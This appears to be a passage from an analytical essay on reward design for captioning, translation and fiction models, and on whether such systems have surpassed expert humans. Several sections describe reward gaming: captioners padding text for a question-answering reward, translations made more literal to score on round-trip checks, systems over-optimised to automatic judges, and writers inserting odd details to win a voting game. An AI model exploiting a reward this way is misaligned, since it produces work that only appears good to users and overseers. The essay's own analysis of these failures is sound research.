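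They did test whether rules carry over to other languages. A language model adapted 100 examples to five new target languages, and about 31 per cent passed both automatic checks and human review. Examples about understanding the source passed most often. For instance, a Hindi idiom that literally mentions "a difference of nineteen and twenty" means that two options are practically the same, so one explanation of it can help score translations into many languages. Rules about the target language's grammar often stopped making sense when that language changed.

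### Scoring a caption by what it tells a reader

Writing rules by hand takes time for every input. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) automates the questions for captions. It treats a caption as good if someone who can't see the image can answer questions about the image by reading the caption.

A large vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, first writes multiple-choice questions and answers for each image. A small one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then tries each question with and without the image. A question stays only if the small model gets it right with the image and wrong without it, which removes questions that general knowledge can answer. About 75,000 images remained after this filtering. During training, the captioner writes several captions of an image, and a language model without vision answers a sample of the questions from each one, with the options shuffled. The caption's reward is

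R(caption) = (1/N) · Σ r_k

where N is the number of questions asked and r_k is 1 if the k-th answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a caption mentions a red frisbee, the reader can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. Xing and colleagues report that earlier rewards from judge models had taught captioners to write too much or too little.

The trained captioner had only 3 billion parameters, but it performed about as well as the 72-billion-parameter model on Prism, a test that also measures how much a language model can learn from a caption. Prism resembles the training reward, so some improvement was to be expected. Other vision models improved on 12 benchmarks when trained on the captions, which is more independent evidence of the captions' quality.

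The small model in the filter was also the captioner that Xing and colleagues trained, so apart from lucky guesses, it could already answer every question they kept. Training mostly taught it to write down details that it could see but had been leaving out. The answers still came from the 72-billion-parameter model, which had to read the image well but didn't need to write good captions, so the method partly avoids the circularity. A developer could go further by drawing charts from known spreadsheets, because the answers would then be right however good the captioner became.

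The reward also encourages captions that are too long. Suppose a photograph has 40 details, the questions are equally likely to ask about any of them, and each question has four options. A caption that covers 4 details earns 0.33 on average, including lucky guesses. One that covers 20 earns 0.63, and one that covers all 40 earns 1. A travel editor who wants one line about the lighthouse would prefer a short caption, which would score low. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the caption starts with the lighthouse or the litter bin, or on how well it reads.

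Invented details can go unpunished too. The questions ask about things in the image, so a caption that adds a non-existent wall clock loses nothing unless the clock leads the reader to answer a question about something else wrongly. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward, which breaks the caption into separate claims, checks each against the image, and penalises the false ones. The paper reports consistent improvements on standard captioning benchmarks. But checking claims this way requires a scorer that can interpret images, and its accuracy at doing so limits the result. A long list of true but trivial details would also do well on both rewards. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the original question-answering reward to video, where a caption can leave out even more.

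### Translating back to the source

A scorer can also test without questions whether a text preserves information. It can translate an English translation back into French and compare the result with the original, or give a caption to an image generator and compare the new picture with the original. This kind of reward catches omissions. If a translator drops "again" from the sentence about Paul and his sister, "encore" probably won't reappear in the French.

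But a wrong translation can pass the round-trip test. "Paul has again put down a rabbit for his sister" translates back to the original French, "Paul a encore posé un lapin à sa sœur". The correct "Paul stood his sister up again" might come back as "Paul a encore fait faux bond à sa sœur", a different idiom with the same meaning, and a word-by-word comparison would give it a lower score. A comparison of meanings could give both translations full marks if the scorer could identify the two French idioms as equivalent, but it still wouldn't rank the correct translation above the wrong one.

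The translation that is easiest to reverse tends to be literal, and a generator could make its translation more reversible by leaving difficult French words untranslated. A caption meant for redrawing the image has the same problem as one meant for answering questions. To reproduce a beach exactly, the image generator needs the position of every pebble, which almost no reader wants.

### Labels that come from the set-up

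Saba and Skiena (2025), in *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*, use repeated translation to produce training data for a scorer. They translate a text back and forth between languages, with a different model or a different language each time, and assume that later copies are worse, so nobody has to rate them. They start from about 115,000 sentences and translate each one 18 times.

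The labels depend on more than a copy's place in the line. Saba and Skiena first scored every copy with xCOMET, an existing metric that had learned from human ratings. They then gave the copy of sentence i in round j the label

label = μ_j + z_i · σ_j

μ_j and σ_j are the average and spread of the scores in round j, and z_i measures how well sentence i survived across all rounds compared with other sentences. Suppose that scores average 0.90 with a spread of 0.05 in an early round, and 0.70 with a spread of 0.15 in a late one. A fragile sentence with z = −1 gets labels of 0.85 and 0.55, and a sturdy one with z = 1 gets 0.95 and 0.85. If one system in the chain translated the fragile sentence very well in the late round, its label would barely change.

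The table compares scorers by how closely they tracked human annotations of translation errors (1 is perfect correlation).

| Scorer | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Trained on repeated translations | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| The same, then trained on human error annotations | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline comparison is 0.60 against 0.51, but the scorer that got 0.60 had been trained on about 105,000 human-annotated examples from the same collection as the test. A scorer trained only on repeated translations was slightly worse than the metric used to produce its labels. The new scorers beat xCOMET at telling which of two texts came earlier in a chain, but this is less surprising because they had been trained on such chains.

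The main limitation for superhuman training is that the chains contain first translations and progressively worse ones, but none better than the first. A scorer trained on them could become good at detecting lost meaning and still be unable to tell which of two faithful translations has the better rhythm. It might even count a free but excellent translation as damaged, because it too departs from the source's wording.

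*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from a party game. In its method, SpyRL, several copies of a model each write a summary or a story from the same material, but one copy, the spy, gets a version with passages masked. Every copy then reads all the texts and votes on which one the spy wrote. Because the program chose the spy, it can check the votes and reward the correct ones.

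The votes also determine the writers' rewards. If there are n writers, the spy gets m_s votes, writer j gets m_j, and the writers other than the spy average m̄, the rewards are

spy: −β · (m_s − m̄)

writer j: β · (m_s − m̄) / (n − 1) − λ · (m_j − m̄)

where β and λ are constants. Suppose there are five writers, three votes go to the spy and two to a writer with a weak summary, and both constants are 1. The spy's reward is −2.5 and the weak writer's is −0.9, while the other three each get 1.1. Training then makes texts that attracted suspicion less likely.

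With an 8-billion-parameter model, SpyRL reached win rates of 75 per cent on summaries and 77 per cent on creative writing, where earlier self-play methods had gained little. Texts that attracted more votes tended to be of lower quality. These results are promising, but a win rate for stories is still a judgment of open-ended writing, so its value depends on the judge.

The game has a definite answer about who the spy is, but not about who wrote well. The paper's pseudocode labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable", because they depend on the voters' opinions. And the better the voters become, the less their votes reveal about how well the other writers wrote. If everyone correctly votes for the spy, all the writers with full information get the same reward, however much their texts differ in quality. A writer who isn't the spy can learn that its text was weaker than the others' only when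 somebody votes for it by mistake.

This teaches writers to prove that they read the whole text. A summary writer can do that by including odd details the spy couldn't know, even if those details crowd out the main point. Story writers face pressure to conform, because a reader may take an unusual choice as a sign that the writer missed part of the material. Missing information can make a story worse, but many stories are flat even though their writers had all the information they needed.

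### A critic with an outside check

Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this difference, using one model to find possible flaws and an outside check to confirm them. In a test on short biographies, a generator writes about a person, a critic names one statement it suspects is false, and a program called FactScore checks that statement against Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if the statement is false, and the generator gets it if the statement is true.

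For an output y, let R(y, c) be 1 if y meets condition c and 0 if it doesn't. An output that meets every condition has a score of

min over c of R(y, c) = 1

A single failure brings the minimum down to 0. A perfect critic would always find a failure if there were one, so one check would be enough. Real critics miss some failures, but training rewards them for finding more. With an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, training with a critic raised the share of correct facts from 65 to 89 per cent. Checking every fact raised it to 87 per cent and took nearly six times as many checks. Training against a conventional reward model raised it to 72 per cent.

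Wu and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Critic with random verdicts from the checker | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |
| Critic that doesn't learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic that learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

With a fixed critic, the generator had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it had learned to state fewer facts. With a learning critic, it stated more correct facts than before training and far fewer false ones. Random verdicts removed the benefit completely, which shows how much the method depends on the check. FactScore also measured the results, so the experiment can't reveal errors that FactScore misses.

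For facts, this breaks the circularity. The critic was a copy of the same base model as the generator, but Wikipedia supplied the missing knowledge, so this could work even if many of the critic's flags were wrong. The method should suit some translation errors too. A critic could flag a rabbit in a translation of "posé un lapin", and a dictionary would show whether it belongs there. But the method would miss errors that no critic flags and errors that the outside source shares.

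Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but they did not test this. A critic could claim that a character has blue eyes in chapter one and brown eyes in chapter nine, and a text search could confirm it. If the critic instead claims that the ending is sentimental, a search can't settle it, so the outside check would have to be a reader or another model. The experiment with random verdicts shows what happens when that check is worthless. A factual check also doesn't measure importance. A composer's biography could get a perfect score for correctly listing her birthplace, schools and addresses, even if it left out her music.

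### When the answer key is an earlier opinion

A comparison between two texts has a checkable answer once somebody has recorded which text they preferred. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They showed a model both responses in random order, asked it to reason about which was better, and rewarded it for naming the preferred one, which a simple program can check.

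In these exercises the model practises judging, and its writing improves even though nobody scores it. This training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average across seven benchmarks from 32.7 to 40.8. Training against a reward model, with the same number of samples and computing power, gave 37.5. Training the model directly to favour the preferred responses over the rejected ones gave only 33.8, so access to the labels doesn't explain most of the gain. Learning to explain why one text is better than another seems to have helped the model write.

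Part of the gain may come from something other than the comparisons, because the method doesn't work with them alone. When the model trained only on these questions, its responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a little training against a reward model, which is the kind of scorer they wanted to avoid. The benefit also shrank to half a point in a model that had not already learned to reason at length before answering.

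The program can check exactly whether the model's choice matches a recorded preference, but not whether that preference was right. If the original raters preferred longer responses, the model earns reward by learning to choose them too. The method therefore still depends on the raters' judgment, just as a reward model does. A model that became a better judge than the raters would lose reward whenever it was right and they were wrong.

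## Has any system been shown to surpass expert humans at these tasks?

If today's scorers have already trained a system to surpass expert humans, the strong form of the circularity argument is false. The usual test is a blind comparison, in which judges rate human and machine outputs without knowing which is which.

Showing that a system surpasses experts requires judges who can recognise work better than an expert's, and a developer could have used those judges as scorers. A convincing win would therefore count against premise 3, however the system was trained. A tie is harder to interpret, because the system may have reached expert level or the judges may have missed a difference. A win can also mislead if the judges rewarded fluency and overlooked mistakes.

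Claims of "human" performance also rest on very different standards:

- An average person who knows both languages.
- The available reference, meaning whatever human version the test happens to include.
- A typical professional working at normal speed.
- The best professional with ample time, like the two scholars who rejected three agency translations and wrote their own.

Only beating the best professionals would show that a system had surpassed human skill. A system could meet the other standards just by making fewer careless mistakes, which a judge can often spot without being an expert.

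### Microsoft's claim of 2018

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. The system learned mainly from human translations, but part of its training rewarded English translations that a second model was likely to translate back into the original Chinese. The final version combined the outputs of nine models.

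Bilingual crowd workers rated how accurately single translated sentences conveyed the source, on a scale from 0 to 100. The test came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition.

| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human, translated from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human, edited from Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
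| Best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Human, official WMT reference | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Microsoft's system tied with the human translation made from scratch and significantly beat the other two human versions. If the official reference had been the only comparison, the same ratings would have supported a claim of superhuman translation. Hassan and colleagues blamed poor references partly on crowd workers who paste text into an online translator, and they commissioned a better reference.

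Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. Parity is easier to reach under this definition when the ratings are few or insensitive to differences in quality. They had enough ratings, at least 1,827 for each system, but the raters were not professional translators and saw each sentence on its own.

### What professionals saw in whole articles

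In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. The translators compared some translations one sentence at a time and others as whole news articles. Those who judged accuracy could see the Chinese source.

| Shown to the translators | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
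|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The professionals had no significant preference when they judged single sentences, so expertise alone did not overturn Microsoft's result, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. In one article about an app, the human translator always used the name "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", each of which might seem acceptable on its own. Like the reward model that needed the whole story, the judges needed to see more of the text to use their skill.

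Toral and colleagues found that professional translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-professionals did. They also found that half of the test's Chinese sentences had themselves been translated from English, which was another problem because translated text tends to be simpler. The human and machine versions of those sentences did not differ significantly, but the human version was clearly better for text originally written in Chinese.

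They also doubted that experienced translators had written the human versions, which contained mistakes such as "take a look of" and "Los Angles". They suspected that some were poorly edited machine translations. The weak human translations had therefore helped the machine in the comparison, but it still lost on text originally written in Chinese.

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of human translator matters by ordering a second professional translation from a different agency, including a check by a native English speaker. Professionals judging whole articles preferred the second translation to the machine's for accuracy by only 50 per cent to 41, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison, the first human translation beat the second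 on accuracy by 64 per cent to 27. One of the researchers then counted errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them.

| Translation | Sentences with any error | Sentences with missing content |
|---|---|---|
| First human | 81 | 22 |
| Second human | 103 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 34 |

The second human translation left out content more often than the machine did, apparently because it was edited for fluency. Even the better professional translation had errors in more than half of its sentences. These are one person's counts, but they suggest that a system could beat much professional work just by avoiding errors.

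### The superhuman claim of 2019

At WMT 2019, crowd workers and machine-translation researchers rated Facebook's system significantly above the human translation from English to German, and level with the human translations from English to Russian and German to English. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) repeated the comparison with 14 evaluators, eight of them translators, who could see the surrounding text.

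From English to Russian, the translators preferred the human version by 42 per cent to 34, so the parity claim failed. From English to German, they preferred the human version by 37 per cent to 35. Toral concludes that the superhuman claim was wrong but that parity held. The evidence for parity is weak, though, because 432 judgements other than ties would be enough to detect a true preference of 55 to 45 only about half the time, even if every judgement were independent.

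The German-to-English test had two human translations, and the result depended on which one evaluators compared with the machine's. The table gives the percentage who preferred the machine's translation, then the percentage who preferred the human's.

| Evaluator | Against the official reference | Against the other human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Translator 1 | 40 to 39 | 34 to 46 |
| Translator 2 | 46 to 42 | 35 to 57 |
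| Non-translator | 59 to 22 | 66 to 19 |

The two translators thought the machine matched one professional and fell short of another. The non-translator, who had advanced German, thought it was far better than both, and also preferred the official reference to the other human translation, whereas both translators had the opposite preference. One person may have unusual taste, but the result shows that a large, consistent win can come from a judge who is looking for something different.

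Toral asks whether a machine should have to match an average professional translator or, as chess programs had to, a champion. A chess champion is whoever wins the most games, but translation has no such rule, so choosing a champion translator also requires a judge.

### Where human translations ranked in 2025

Systems have improved greatly since then. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional agencies' translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. WMT groups translations whose ratings are too close to separate statistically, so in the other nine pairs at least one system scored significantly higher than the human translation.

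The organisers had also made the test harder for machines. For news, speech and social-media posts, they used a model to predict which source texts systems would translate badly, and picked those. Raters saw whole documents, marked errors and usually gave each passage a score out of 100. This addressed much of the criticism of the 2018 test.

The raters still differed between language pairs. The table sorts the 13 pairs for which Kocmi and colleagues list the human translation's group.

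| Who rated the translations | Human translation in the top group | Human translation below it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators, and some linguists | English to Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | English to Chinese |
| Bilingual speakers with good records on the crowd-work platform Toloka | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian |
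| Linguists, researchers, students and annotators at Charles University | None | English to Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian |

Human translations were in the top group in five of the six language pairs that professionals rated, but in only one of the other seven. This fits the older finding that less expert judges rate machine translation more favorably. But raters were not assigned to languages at random, and the languages differ in other ways. For example, systems have much less Icelandic and Estonian text to learn from than Russian or German. A proper test would have professionals and non-professionals rate the same translations.

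The clearest case of machines surpassing humans is Chinese, where professionals rated machine translations above the human one. But the raters agreed only weakly with one another, with a correlation of 0.23 on a shared set of passages. For Icelandic, translators with up to 25 years of experience ranked the human version alone in first place, 20 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall that year.

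Some of the rating looks hurried. The two Ukrainian raters spent about 23 seconds on each passage, and passages averaged around 100 words. At 250 words a minute, it takes 24 seconds to read the translation without comparing it with the source. Raters of English to Japanese and English to Chinese took about 90 seconds or more.

Weak reference translations could also explain some of the machines' wins. Different agencies translated into different languages. The Russian translation finished in the third group and had the lowest average score from two LLM judges. But the Ukrainian translation had the highest average score from the same judges and still finished in the second group. Either the Ukrainian raters missed its advantages or the best machines were better than a good agency.

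The best systems scored above 98 out of 100 on a story translated from English into Japanese, Chinese or Serbian, so an exceptional translation could have beaten them by at most two points. Kocmi and colleagues warn that scoring translations by marking their errors can give a high score to one that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

These wins are also hard to credit to a particular scorer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closed, general-purpose model that the organisers simply prompted to translate. We can learn more about training by comparing the automatic and human scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, yet human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. Some teams had used one of the competition's automatic judges as a reward in training. Choosing a winner by automatic scores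 alone would have given the wrong result, as we would expect if systems were over-optimised for those scores.

Machine translations sometimes beat human ones even under closer inspection. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* used a more detailed method to re-rate eight systems from an earlier competition. WMT's ratings had put seven of them in one group, but the new method separated the eight into seven groups, which means the original raters had missed many real differences. Machine translations still surpassed the human reference on accuracy. It is therefore fairly safe to say that some systems now beat the available references at getting the meaning right. The rankings changed with the aspect of quality being measured, so a system that beats the reference on accuracy is not necessarily better in other ways.

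The 2026 competition may not settle whether any system surpasses expert translators. WMT (2026) encourages the people who write references to start from machine output, and many language pairs will have no human reference. Human raters will score every system and compare translations directly. This should show which system is best, but an edited machine translation is not an independent measure of what a person can do.

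None of these tests gave the best available translators unlimited time. Systems can also have gaps that an average score doesn't show. Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark still found sentences that they could translate correctly but the leading systems could not.

### Captions that beat human descriptions

Blind human preferences are better evidence of caption quality than CIDEr scores, on which systems passed humans years ago. In *CapArena* (2025), Cheng and colleagues collected more than 6,000 human choices between pairs of detailed image captions. They found that leading models such as GPT-4o matched or surpassed the human-written captions, while most open models still trailed.

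This win is easier to believe than one in translation, because a judge can check a caption against the image. But the human standard is also lower, since describing everything in a photograph takes patience more than rare skill. That gives a model an advantage, because people get tired of listing background objects. The judges may also have rewarded captions for sounding thorough, and they could easily overlook an object that both captions left out.

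The human captions were general descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that a model would beat a museum's caption writer or a picture editor at saying the one thing readers need. GPT-4o is also a closed model, so we can't trace its win to a caption scorer.

### Fiction in the style of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested three leading AI models against writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes. Both groups wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

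When the researchers only prompted the models, with instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and anything lower means a preference for the human writing. Lay readers gave mixed verdicts. A developer who asked only lay readers would have had little idea how much the experts disliked the same text.

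The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style. Lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. The human writers had professional training, so the usual complaint about careless references is weaker here than in translation.

But the model learned to write this way by fine-tuning on books by celebrated authors, not from a scorer, so people had already supplied the target skill in full. It beat trained writers at imitating an author, a task that suits a system trained on everything that author published, but it did not have to beat the author. Its advantage was much larger in style than in quality, which also suggests that imitation was its main strength. To test the circularity argument, a developer would have to train a model against a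 scorer and show that it wrote better than the authors whose books it had learned from.

The experts may have changed their minds because the fine-tuned model became a better writer, or because it lost the habits that gave machine writing away. The researchers' analysis supports a mixture of the two. Much of the reversal came from losing typical AI quirks, such as frequent clichés, and the best AI detectors flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned excerpts, compared with 97 per cent of the prompted ones. Removing clichés does improve prose, but a 450-word excerpt gives readers little chance to notice a weak plot or a character who never develops, and a novelist's skill shows most in longer work.
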